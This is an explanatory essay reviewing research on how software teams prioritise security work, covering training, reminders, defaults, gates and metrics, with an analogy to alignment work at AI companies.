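# Why exhortation and training rarely change engineering priorities, and what does

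## How do software teams decide what to work on first?

Software security means building programs that withstand attack. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and the US standards agency NIST identified more than 18,000 in 2021. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) point out in *DASP* that developers keep introducing new ones even though hundreds of free online resources teach them how to avoid it. For decades, software companies have told developers to put security first and taught them how, while usually rewarding them for shipping fast.

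AI companies now face a version of this problem. A machine-learning (ML) engineer, someone who builds, trains, tests or deploys machine-learning models, can spend a week making the next model more capable or checking whether the current one behaves as intended. People have been trying to shift this kind of choice in software security for much longer. Understanding their attempts requires some knowledge of how work gets to the top of a team's list.

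### From request to release

A team that looks after a login page might receive two suggestions in the same week. A customer asks for a "keep me logged in" box, and an engineer who notices that the page allows unlimited password guesses suggests locking an account for a while after ten wrong ones. Both ideas go on one list, which developers call the backlog. *From Backlog Items to Security Guidance* (García Núñez, Angermeir and Moyón Constante, 2026) follows an international standard in defining a backlog as a collection of features or requirements, typically sorted by "value priority".

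In Scrum, a common framework for teams of about ten people or fewer, one person, the product owner, decides the order of the work. *The 2020 Scrum Guide* (2020) states that anyone who wants a different order has to convince the product owner. The team works in sprints, which are fixed periods of a month or less. At the start of each sprint, the team agrees on a goal, and the developers discuss the items with the product owner and pick the ones they think they can finish. Everything else waits, so the lock on wrong guesses can be put off for many sprints without anyone deciding against it.

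Security work may also be hard to spot. García Núñez and colleagues had nine security practitioners label 288 backlog items from two public software projects, and the practitioners marked about 28% as relevant to security by majority vote. Backlog items rarely carry such a label in practice. Citing earlier industry case studies, the researchers add that teams under pressure put off slow security tasks, which come back later as "security debt".

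If the customer's box wins, an engineer writes the code, or has an AI system write it. The change then goes to code review, where another engineer reads it before it joins the shared code. *Modern Code Review*, a study that drew on 9 million reviewed changes at Google, describes tool-based review as the norm across a wide variety of open-source and industrial systems. At Google, a colleague must mark almost every change "looks good to me" before its author can add it to the codebase. An owner of that part of the code and someone qualified in the style of the programming language must also approve it, though one reviewer often fills all the roles. The company admits that the rule slows engineers down, but keeps it partly because people would otherwise cut corners and promise themselves to write the missing tests later.

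Smaller firms are less strict. For *We are a startup to the core*, Keküllüoğlu and Acar (2022) interviewed 16 developers at Turkish startups. Nine had a review process and six had none, partly for lack of time.

Automated tests, small programs that check whether the new code does what it should, run alongside review. Many teams add static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it. *Software Engineering at Google* (Henderson, 2017) describes how that company then released its code. A release started from the latest version that had passed every automatic test. It went to a "staging" server for a small group to try, then usually to a few "canary" servers that handled a slice of real traffic, and finally to everyone. Weekly or fortnightly releases were a common goal. Any launch that users would notice also needed approval from people outside the team, who checked it against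 legal, privacy, security and reliability requirements. This account is old and covers one very rich company, so it is a better guide to what a thorough process looks like than to what most teams do.

Nearly all of these checks apply to work that somebody has already chosen to do. A reviewer can object to a badly built "keep me logged in" box, but no test will fail because there is no lockout after too many wrong password guesses, unless someone has thought to write that test. In Henderson's account, an outsider is most likely to ask about the missing lockout during the security approval at launch, and by then the team wants to ship.

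### Who sets the order, and what earns praise

The product owner rarely decides alone. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), an interview study, found that the technical lead, the product owner or the head of security had more say than others over a team's priorities. One interviewee said that business value normally decides, and that their firm counted security as business value. Projects close to their release date got higher priority. At the Turkish startups, Keküllüoğlu and Acar heard that management, sales teams, team leads and product managers chose the features. One developer there put speed above testing because requests change so often that a test written today may be irrelevant tomorrow.

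Large companies are not necessarily more orderly about choosing work. After more than ten years at Google, and after becoming a manager, Henderson still did not fully understand how the company approved or cancelled projects. Google had a well-defined process for launches but none for deciding which projects to start.

Pay and job security also influence what engineers work on first. *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) reports that engineers mentioned pay rises, promotions and annual bonuses tied to performance reviews, as well as performance improvement plans, the formal warning stage that can end in dismissal. Henderson writes that managers at Google could award a bonus on the spot for completing a project. These incentives don't exclude security, and one engineer in the accountability study linked his prospects to writing good code. Still,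 a finished feature is easier to describe to a promotion committee than a security measure nobody noticed. Deadlines, rivals and performance reviews together produce velocity pressure, the pressure to deliver features or models quickly, which can outweigh what an engineer knows about security.

### Work that succeeds when nothing happens

If the lock on wrong guesses works, an attacker gives up and the team sees no more than if no attacker had come, so the engineer who built the lock has little to show for it. Developers told Larios-Vargas and colleagues that they usually notice the delays that security practices cause and not the immediate benefits. One said, "Making it work is more important in my organization than doing it securely."

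Alignment work is similar. It involves making an AI model behave as intended and checking whether it does. For an ML engineer, that can mean writing evaluations (repeatable tests of how a model behaves or what it can do), watching a training run for signs of misbehaviour, or changing the training when those signs appear. When this work succeeds, the model doesn't deceive or sabotage anyone, so there is no specific event to point to as evidence of the success.

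Here too, the disruption from a precaution shows up promptly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on one class of models to more secure research environments. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of processors allotted to those models in the affected work fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, with most of the freed capacity going to other models. No comparable figure exists for the incidents that the restriction prevented, if it prevented any. The comparison with security is imperfect, since an evaluation can catch a model misbehaving before release and give the engineer a result to show, though a security test can do the same if someone has scheduled one.

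AI systems now write much of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that coding agents, which write and change code over many steps with little supervision, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google gave the 75% figure in April and that engineers approve the code. People still decide what to work on. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

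### Seven ways to move a task up the list

Someone who wants the team to build that lock, and to take similar work seriously afterwards, has several kinds of lever to pull.

| Lever | What it is | On the login page |
|---|---|---|
| Exhortation | An appeal to care more about something, which leaves time, tools and rewards unchanged | The head of engineering emails everyone that security is their responsibility |
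| Secure-coding training | Teaching developers to recognise and avoid the programming errors that attackers exploit | The team takes a half-day course on how attackers steal and guess passwords |
| Shift left | Moving checks and responsibility for security to earlier stages of development | Static analysis flags an unsafe password check as the engineer writes it, not a week before release |
| Default | What happens if the engineer does nothing special | The company's standard login component locks accounts after ten wrong guesses unless someone switches that off |
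| Gate | A check that stops a change or release until it passes or someone grants an exception | The page cannot go live until a test confirms that the lock works |
| Metric | A number that someone tracks about the work | A dashboard shows how many days each known login flaw has stayed open |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay, or face a penalty, for harm or for breaking a rule | A regulator fines the company after attackers guess their way into customers' accounts |

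Larios-Vargas and colleagues use the Behaviour Change Wheel, a scheme from psychology that classifies ways of changing behaviour and combines 19 earlier models. Its central claim is that people do something when they are capable of it, have the opportunity, and want to do it more than whatever competes with it. Training adds capability, and exhortation, which would count as persuasion in this scheme, works on motivation. Neither gives the login team a free afternoon to build the lock. A default changes the surroundings instead, a gate restricts what people can do, and liability creates an expectation of punishment.

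Real practices can fit more than one of these categories. Code review is a gate, but Google also counts it as part of shifting left because it catches errors before they become expensive to fix. Gates also tend to have exceptions. A waiver is a recorded exception that lets work through a gate it has not passed. Google had something close to a waiver in 2017. The owner of a piece of code could add an urgent change before review, and the author and named reviewer then received repeated automatic reminders until the review was done.

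Metrics fit the scheme least well, because a number has little effect until somebody cares about it. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* offers customers a count of the code changes merged with its coding agent's help. The company calls merged changes an incomplete measure but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about, "shipping features". The lock would add no more to that count than a new colour for the login button. Meta has gone further and made a number a goal. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta expected 65% of engineers on some teams to write more than three-quarters of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026.

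### How to tell whether a lever worked

Claims that a course or a tool "works" can rest on very different kinds of evidence, and it helps to rank those kinds by strength.

The weakest evidence that a course worked is that participants liked it, as when the login team fills in a form afterward and says the day was useful. Even experts are poor judges of how much something has helped them. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

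At the next level up, participants scored better on a quiz. The developers can pick the unsafe password check out of four options, which shows that they learned something but not that they will remember it just before a release. At the level above that, they wrote safer code in a laboratory, where researchers gave them a login page to build and inspected the result. That is real behaviour, though in a setting with no product owner and no customer waiting. At the top level, fewer flaws reached users. This is the result everyone wants and the hardest to measure, because a flaw is counted only once someone finds it, so a team that starts looking harder can appear to get worse.

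Every rung needs a comparison group, a set of similar people or teams who did not get the course over the same period. Say the login team takes its course, and the flaws that reach users fall from 20 in the year before to 12 in the year after. Eight fewer sounds impressive. But a company may well buy a course after an unusually bad year, and an unusually bad year tends to give way to a more ordinary one whatever anybody does. The team might also have switched to a safer login component, or released less. Now suppose that similar teams without the course went from 19 flaws to 12. The estimated effect of the course is the difference between the two changes:

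(20 − 12) − (19 − 12) = 1 flaw.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the course both groups would have changed by the same amount.

The lower levels of training evaluation have similar problems. People often do better on a quiz the second time they see it. In a laboratory, developers who know that researchers will inspect their code may take more care than usual. Satisfaction forms would also benefit from a comparison, since some of the praise may reflect enjoyment of a day away from regular work.

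The best way to form the groups is a randomised trial, which assigns the course by chance. With enough teams, the two groups will be alike on average at the start, including in ways nobody thought to measure, such as how much each manager cares about security. Relying on volunteers undermines this, because the teams that sign up for a security course are probably the keen ones. Another problem with trials inside a company is that engineers review each other's code, so what they learn spreads to colleagues who didn't take the course. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals reduces this spread but leaves fewer units to compare.

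Researchers often can't randomise, so they look for a comparison that arose on its own. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and used the differences in timing to estimate the tools' effects. Agents raised coding productivity, but code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, which offset part of the gain. The design's weakness is that the firms chose their own adoption dates. If a firm adopted agents in the same month that it reorganised its teams, the estimate for that firm combines both effects, and a dataset of 300 million work events does not by itself separate them.

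## Does secure-coding training lead developers to ship safer code?

Secure-coding training can probably lead developers to ship safer code, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in software that real customers use. In small studies, trained developers left fewer flaws in their code, and one team began examining its own product's weaknesses and later fixed some of them. Another team learned a lot from an audit and a three-day workshop but kept building features as before.

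The ideal study would randomly assign secure-coding training to teams and then count the flaws that reached users, but no such trial seems to exist. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, report that they found no studies of how the training affects software security. However, a 2020 master's thesis had tried to measure this effect at a single company, and a small experiment followed in April 2026. The rest of the evidence comes from a coding contest, close observation of a few teams, and trials of a different kind of security training.

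### What training developers get

The three researchers, from University College Cork, also surveyed developers worldwide. They asked more than 350 popular programming experts to share the survey online, and at least 50 did. When it closed in January 2022, they had 962 valid responses from people who code often.

*Training developers to code securely* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2024) reports that 39.6% of respondents had been offered training in software security or privacy, 51.5% had not, and 8.9% chose "not applicable". The 2026 article combines the last two groups and reports that just over 60% had never been offered any. That grouping is slightly harsh, since some who chose "not applicable" may work alone and have no employer to offer a course.

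The 39.6% figure overstates how many people had secure-coding training. Of the 381 who said yes, 40 described general advice, such as how to avoid scam emails, and 27 described training on privacy only. Only 220, or 23% of everyone surveyed, described training in secure coding. The other 94 gave no description or an irrelevant one. Even if all 94 had been trained in secure coding, the share would be only 33%.

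Ryan, who classified the answers, judged the training very relevant in 91 of the 220 descriptions and slightly relevant in 69. The frequency of training was harder to establish, because there was no question about it and most people wrote only about a sentence. At least 31 had training once a year or only once. In total, 36 people, under 4% of the sample, described training that was both relevant and at least monthly, though the true number is probably higher. Five people volunteered that they had missed training they were offered, one of them because of "project pressures".

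Opinions of the courses varied. Six respondents spoke well of Secure Code Warrior, a commercial platform that shows developers flawed code and asks them to pick the right fix. A seventh called it "mostly a waste of time" because it covered problems their team never had. Such comments are useful for choosing a course, but they are weak evidence of whether it works. Surveys by the companies that sell the courses deserve even less weight, because the seller decides whom to ask and which answers to publish, and has an interest in the result.

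Training also competes for the small amount of time people spend on security. Ryan and colleagues asked about 12 common security practices, such as running static analysis during code review and hiring outsiders to attack the product. Among respondents whose workplace had all 12, 91% said their team gave security a lot or a great deal of priority. Yet 59% of them spent about two hours a week or less on it. Ryan and colleagues point out that this may be less bad than it sounds, because security could be so much a part of ordinary work that nobody counts the hours separately.

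In the same study, more than half of those who had been through a breach caused by a flaw in the code reported improving their practices in the long term. About a quarter of the individuals and teams did not improve at all, and the rest made changes but dropped them within a few months. It's discouraging that so many made no lasting change, because a breach is a more forceful lesson than any course.

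These figures could be too optimistic, because people who volunteer for a security survey may care more about security than most developers do. The answers are also almost five years old, from a time when few developers had an AI system writing their code.

### The case against training, and how thin it is

Ryan and colleagues reject what they call a "gradually assembled academic consensus" that training does not make code safer. One of their reasons is Ryan's long experience as a software developer, which is not much of an argument. Their better argument is that the research behind this consensus is weak.

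Much of the evidence comes from one contest, called Build It, Break It, Fix It, in which teams wrote software to a specification and then tried to break into each other's programs. Some contestants had taken a related online course. The organisers reported in a 2016 paper that the course seemed to have quite a large effect, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). If the course had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that big about nine times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five.

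Later papers stated the finding more strongly. Two papers in 2020 analysed the same contest and reported no significant effect, and one of them concluded that experience and training probably have "at most, a small impact". A later literature review by Mokhberi and Beznosov cited that paper and called for more research into why education was not working. Ryan and colleagues traced these citations and object that the original data never showed that training fails. They are right about the statistics, because a result that narrowly misses the significance threshold is not evidence of no effect. They add that contestants who skipped the course may have learned secure coding elsewhere, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. But the contest doesn't show that training works either, because the contestants who took the course may have been more motivated to begin with.

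Another laboratory study, by Oliveira and colleagues, is harder to interpret. Developers modified and commented on vulnerable code. According to the paper's text, those who had taken security classes did better, but one of its tables gives a correlation of −0.313, which would mean they did slightly worse. Ryan and colleagues could not tell which was correct. The minus sign may only reflect how the researchers numbered the answers.

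Some of the scepticism doesn't depend on these studies. In 2008 Wurster and van Oorschot argued that it was better to create technical safeguards and make developers use them than to rely on education to change developers' behaviour. Their argument is about where to spend money, so it could be correct even if training helps a little. Ryan and colleagues agree that better tools matter, but they think developers still need to understand the weak points of their languages and tools. They cite one study in which developers with secure-coding training were also more likely to adopt security tools.

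Many people recommend training developers, some doubt it, and very few have tested it, so "consensus" may be too strong a word. The same three researchers cite half a dozen works that stress the importance of training.

### Studies that checked the code

In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training led developers to write safer code with an AI assistant based on a large language model (LLM). Twelve developers, half of them with six or more years' experience, each built parts of a system for managing user accounts, including registration, login and password reset, once before training and once after. Both times, they started from the same empty project and used the same version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

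The training taught participants about security, then gave them a scheme for working out where in a system to prevent a given flaw, and finally a template for writing requests to the AI. For example, they learned to request a password-reset page by spelling out who may use it, what input it should reject and what happens when something goes wrong. Half the developers began with one of two sets of tasks and half with the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not by itself explain a change.

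Two of the researchers then went through all 24 submissions by hand. The results, added up across the 12 developers, were as follows.

| Severity of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 | 5 |
| High | 80 | 54 |
| Medium | 38 | 33 |
| Low | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 162 | 111 |

Kharma and colleagues combined these numbers into a score, with four points for each critical weakness, three for high, two for medium and one for low. The total fell 38%, from 432 to 267. Nine developers' scores improved, two stayed the same and one got worse.

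The gains were uneven. Weaknesses that gave users access to forbidden data or functions fell from 30 to 14, and problems with logins and passwords fell from 47 to 26. Weaknesses in encryption and the handling of secrets barely changed, from 16 to 15, while failures to protect against overload and abuse rose from 13 to 15. Kharma and colleagues think the training helped most where a developer could state the rule in a request to the AI, and that elsewhere the result depended more on the default settings of the underlying software. After training, the average submission still had more than nine weaknesses.

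The main problem with the study is that everyone did the untrained run first, so by the second run they had already used the AI assistant and worked on similar tasks. No group did both runs without the training in between, which rules out a difference-in-differences estimate. The reviewers were also co-authors, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias. Some of the improvement may have come from being reminded about security rather than from the teaching, since developers in a series of password-storage experiments wrote safer code when simply asked to. The researchers didn't test the participants again later, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

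Šmarjov's master's thesis, *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (2020), comes closer to measuring whether developers ship safer code. It examines a technology company with operations in Estonia that ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. An engineer led each of the company's development projects, and some of these leads had taken part in a practical security exercise run by the training firm Rangeforce. Some projects had also filled in a checklist of 202 secure-coding requirements from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

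Šmarjov matched the bounty reports to 78 projects that had worked on the company's web application. Outsiders had found at least one vulnerability in 12 of the 50 projects with a trained lead (24%) and in 13 of the 28 without one (46%). They had also found vulnerabilities in 10 of the 45 projects that completed the checklist (22%) and in 15 of the 33 that did not (45%). Completing the checklist was also associated with less severe vulnerabilities and smaller bounties, but training was not significantly associated with either.

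Strangers found these vulnerabilities in released software for money, which makes them a much more realistic measure than a quiz or a laboratory task. The comparison between projects is weaker because nobody assigned the training at random, so the trained leads may have been more careful to begin with. The company introduced the training in 2017 and the checklist in 2018, and the bounty data stop in December 2019. Projects with a trained lead or a completed checklist may have been more recent on average, which would have given outsiders less time to find their flaws. Šmarjov also had to match each vulnerability by hand to the project that caused it, with help from project leads and the security team, and warns that some matches could be wrong.

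Both studies suggest that training helps, and their weaknesses differ enough that their agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat. But neither study rules out another cause for most of the improvement.

### Trials of phishing training

The strongest available causal evidence on whether workplace security training changes what people do comes from large randomised trials of another kind of training, which teaches staff to spot phishing emails. These emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password.

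UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation, ran a randomised trial of phishing training in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Over eight months of the trial, more than 19,500 employees each received one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups. Anyone in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, a click opened a short lesson, which was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just clicked on.

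Training helped only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, about 12% of people in the trained groups clicked, compared with just under 14% in the untrained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, as four of the ten show.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
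| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

This is also why the study needed a control group. Without one, an organisation that sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June would have seen the share of people who clicked fall sharply, and the training would have appeared very effective. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

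One likely reason for the small effect is that few people took the lesson. Only those who clicked saw it, and more than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. People completed 24% of them. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one and didn't finish. Interactive lessons may work when people complete them, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because employees who finished a page of tips showed no such advantage. However, an interactive lesson takes more effort to complete, so the people who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a page of tips.

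Earlier trials were no more encouraging. As Ho and colleagues recount, Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that those who received this kind of training clicked more often than those who received none. In a later, smaller study, Lain and colleagues found a small benefit. But employees who only got emails warning them about the consequences of failing again did just as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reminder.

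Ho and colleagues also found that staff who had recently finished the mandatory yearly security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months before. This is only a correlation, and it would miss any benefit that lasted the whole year, but it counts against the idea that the course gives strong protection that then wears off.

These numbers don't apply directly to secure-coding training, because writing code is very different from deciding whether to click a link. An employee decides about an email in seconds, while busy with something else, and the sender can keep changing the trick. A developer usually has hours to write a login page, can look things up, and then has tests and a colleague's review to catch mistakes. A course can also teach a developer a technique that prevents a whole class of flaws, whereas no single rule works for every deceptive email. For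 example, some attackers type database commands into a form in the hope that the program will run them. A developer who has learned to keep user input separate from the commands can stop this every time, however cleverly the attacker writes the text.

The lack of attention is more likely to carry over to developers. The hospital staff closed the lesson to get back to other work, and developers with a deadline have the same reason to click through a compulsory video. A few of Ryan's respondents described training that amounted to reading a document and signing it. An effect as small as the one in San Diego would not be surprising for a course like that.

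### A team that learned a lot and changed little

Better teaching doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Can security become a routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) followed a software group whose members had expert attention and a hands-on workshop and said they wanted to improve. In the earlier *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, three of the same researchers (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller) give more detail about what appears to be the same group.

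The group's 37 members worked for a major software vendor, in seven Scrum teams across Asia, Europe and North America. Their product was a web dashboard for business data. The members who answered a first questionnaire considered themselves good at software development but knew little about security. Their employer hired consultants for a penetration test, in which experts attack a product to find its vulnerabilities. After two months the consultants had found 56 vulnerabilities and rated 24 of them critical. They entered each one into the list the developers already used to track problems.

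A month later, 23 of the 37 members attended a three-day workshop. It began with a talk on why security matters, followed by hacking exercises and a group hacking contest. Two researchers sat in and saw that the developers were focused and enjoyed the work. The workshop may well have been needed, because eight of the 12 members who answered a questionnaire just before it had not yet looked at the test results.

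The developers had solved only 4% of the problems before the workshop, but they fixed about 77% in the two months after it and eventually dealt with nearly all of them. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the workshop was responsible, since the product's release schedule might have led the developers to fix the problems then anyway.

Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 members of the group. Many said the main result was "awareness", and some called the workshop an eye-opener. When asked what had changed in their daily work, the interviewees could not name anything specific. One Scrum team had added a few general reminders to a checklist, such as considering whether a new feature might create vulnerabilities. Nobody could name a person responsible for the product's security.

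The interviews also suggest why. Developers received no extra time for security and expected no credit for it. One said that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Managers had wanted fewer open problems, and the number did fall. Beyond that, they saw security as a quality each team should maintain itself, and they thought the training was enough to make that happen. Poller and colleagues report that the group treated the vulnerabilities as part of stabilising the product and did not change how it developed features. Members agreed that something needed to change, but they defended the arrangements that hindered change.

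A year of observation can show in detail how a workshop's effect fades, which a before-and-after count of flaws could not. But this was one group, with no similar group for comparison, and Türpe and colleagues do not describe a second penetration test. The developers might have started writing safer code without visibly changing their routines. The workshop's consultant was also good at explaining attacks but rarely joined in discussions of how to fix the problems, a gap that other courses could avoid.

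### Training built around the team's own product

Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating Software Security*, blame the disappointing outcome mainly on that gap, whereas Türpe and colleagues put more weight on how the company organised its work. Weir and colleagues designed workshops that deal with both, starting from the fact that developers rarely control their own time. Developers therefore need both to learn about security and to be able to persuade the product manager, whose role is much the same as that of the product owner in Scrum.

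The programme's three short workshops together take less than a working day, with no security expert in the room. In the first, developers play a game as product managers, choosing which security improvements to pay for and then finding out which attacks get through. Stopping every attack is almost impossible, so players learn that security involves business choices. In the second workshop, the team considers its own product and answers the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" Everyone gets three red and three black stickers to vote for the threats that are most likely and those that would do the most damage. The team picks the four or so that matter most and roughly estimates the cost of dealing with them. The team then has to present the improvements in terms that matter to a product manager. Weir and colleagues had noticed that warnings of disaster tend not to work, because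 managers find it hard to weigh a possible catastrophe against a new feature.

The engineer on the login team who noticed the unlimited password guesses could then bring the product owner a ranked problem, a cost and a reason customers would care.

Weir and colleagues tried the workshops with 88 developers in eight organisations. They conclude that the workshops helped teams identify security issues and get product managers to prioritise them, especially when the team knew little about security and its own leaders ran the sessions. *Using Workshops to Improve Security in Software Development Teams* (Weir, 2020) reports on two year-long rounds of trials with 19 teams in 11 organisations, which probably include the same eight. These results are encouraging, but the people who evaluated the workshops had also designed them. The 2022 evidence comes from interviews and 47 hours of workshop discussions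 and presentations, so it shows what developers said and decided but not whether their products ended up with fewer vulnerabilities.

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) looks closely at how such a change can happen in one small team. Situated learning means picking up knowledge by using it in real work alongside people who already have it. For the study, a doctoral student joined a software company as an engineer and worked there three days a week for eight months. About two months before the student arrived, management had told the team to adopt a secure development process.

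The instruction had little effect for the first three months. Two engineers, one with a background in security, worked through tasks from two official security frameworks, separately from the team's planned work. Their updates at the morning meeting were brief. The security engineer complained that they were putting in a lot of time "but nothing is being done about it".

The security engineer began to map out how someone might attack the team's own products and shared the first version with everyone. The discussion drew attention to some serious problems. One product used the same secret key for different customers, and another key was on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The security engineer proposed a meeting in which every engineer would score the risk of each problem and explain any score that differed from the others. When one engineer tried to go along with the majority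 to save time, the lead engineer insisted on a reason.

After these meetings, engineers began to raise security without prompting. Several added checks on what users could type into forms, and asked colleagues where to find existing code to copy. One warned another team about a possible vulnerability in its application. Tuladhar and colleagues attribute the change to engineers seeing how security applied to the code they worked on every day. The group that Poller and colleagues followed had also learned about flaws in its own product, but from consultants who then left, whereas these engineers learned from a colleague they could keep asking.

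Again, this was a single team, with only five software engineers. It worked on security-related products and had management's backing, which probably made it more receptive than most teams. The student had a security background, found one of the key problems and helped build demonstration attacks, so the team in effect had a second expert for much of the week. A team without that help might have moved more slowly or not at all.

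Even with these advantages, security work often failed to get onto the schedule. During the eight months, the team recorded 15 security problems outside the official frameworks. It approved eight for development and put six into a sprint. At one planning meeting, after the team had agreed on a few security items, the lead engineer suggested that they now add "some real tickets". New customer requests displaced two of the security items that had made it into a sprint.

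## What happens when developers are told that security matters?

The lead engineer who asked for "some real tickets" worked at a company where management had already told the team to develop software securely. Such instructions seem to work better when they are tied more closely to a particular piece of work. Developers often store passwords securely when the task description tells them to, but mostly don't when it says nothing about security. There is much less evidence that codes of ethics, company memos or public pledges change anything by themselves. In the best-known success, Microsoft also provided two months of working time and later added compulsory checks.

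Asking for security as part of a task differs somewhat from exhortation because it changes what the person paying for the work will accept as finished. A memo about the importance of security doesn't change the requirements of any task.

### Asking for secure password storage

A website should store a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself, so that anyone who steals the database can't simply read the passwords. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A good design also adds a salt, a random value that gives two people with the same password different hashes, and uses a deliberately slow function so that guessing billions of passwords takes a long time.

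*If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) describes two laboratory studies in which 40 computer science students built the registration process for a university social network. Half were told to store the passwords securely, and 12 of those 20 did so at least to some degree. None of the other 20, who were told nothing about security, stored the passwords securely, though two tried before giving up. Of the 28 students who submitted insecure code, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer.

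To test that excuse, the researchers posed as a start-up that had just lost the developer of its sports photo-sharing site. They hired freelancers online to finish the registration page for either €100 or €200, and again asked only half of them to store passwords securely. The table shows how many freelancers hashed the passwords in their first submission, excluding one who suspected that the job was a study.

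| | Offered €100 | Offered €200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for secure storage | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 | 13 of 21 |
| Not asked | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 21 |

The request made a large difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The effect of pay is less clear. Half of the better-paid freelancers hashed the passwords, compared with 30% of the others, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance among 42 people. Naiakshina and colleagues advise against dismissing pay on this evidence, since a sample this small could reveal only large effects.

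The researchers randomly assigned developers to groups before offering them the job, and many turned it down. When the description mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted the €100 offer, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. Developers who felt unsure about security may have declined, in which case the request worked partly by selecting better developers rather than by changing what developers did.

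Eighteen freelancers had stored the passwords as plain text, and the "start-up" sent each of them a message asking whether they could also store the password securely. Twelve of the 18 then hashed the passwords. A lack of skill is a harder explanation to accept here, because these were the same people only a few hours or days later. One called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, and another asked for an extra €20.

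The ten-minute fix was still weak because it had no salt and used MD5, an old hash function so fast that attackers can try enormous numbers of guesses. The researchers counted any hash as "secure" but also scored each solution from 0 to 7, where 6 roughly matches the industry standard. Only five of the 21 freelancers who received the request at the start reached 6 with their first submission, compared with two of the 21 who didn't receive it. Eight freelancers ended up using Base64, which only rewrites the password in a different set of characters, so anyone can reverse it. One of them believed it was "very tough to decrypt". The request got people to try but didn't include instructions, and training can help with that.

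Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, reports that 36 company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students did, but that asking them for security still had a significant effect. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, add that freelancers behaved much the same when they knew they were in a study. The finding has held across several groups of participants and settings, although nearly all the evidence concerns one task, and one research group did most of the work.

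A vaguer instruction seems to do less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), some developers had to write a specification before coding, which could have prompted them to think about security. They stored passwords only slightly more securely than the others. Across both groups, 38% of developers hashed the passwords and 14% added a salt.

Developers who use AI assistants still need to be asked for security, at least with the versions that researchers have tested. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated the password task with 21 students and 80 freelancers. They told some to use an AI tool, some to store the passwords securely, some to do both and some to do neither. Among the freelancers, the security instruction significantly improved the result, and adding the instruction to use AI did not weaken that effect. One student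 who had not been given the security instruction asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. ChatGPT recommended a good hash function and several other changes, and the student copied in everything except the hash function. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and newer assistants may be more likely to hash a password without being asked.

This suggests that the login team could make an improvement with almost no effort, by having the product owner add a sentence about wrong guesses to the task description. But the product owner, rather than the developer, would then have to know about the problem and remember to mention it. In the freelancer study, at least ten developers said that asking for security was the client's job.

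### Asking reviewers to look for flaws

Asking code reviewers to consider security also helps. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 150 people, most of them professional developers. Each reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted vulnerabilities. It wrote private user data to a log file when an error occurred, and it hashed passwords with MD5.

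Reviewers in the control group received no special instructions. The researchers told everyone else that they were interested in security problems and explained what a vulnerability is. Some of those reviewers also got a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items that all applied to the code they were reviewing. The table shows the share of each group that found each flaw.

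| Group | Private data in the log | Outdated hash function |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Request to focus on security (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Request and general checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Request and tailored checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

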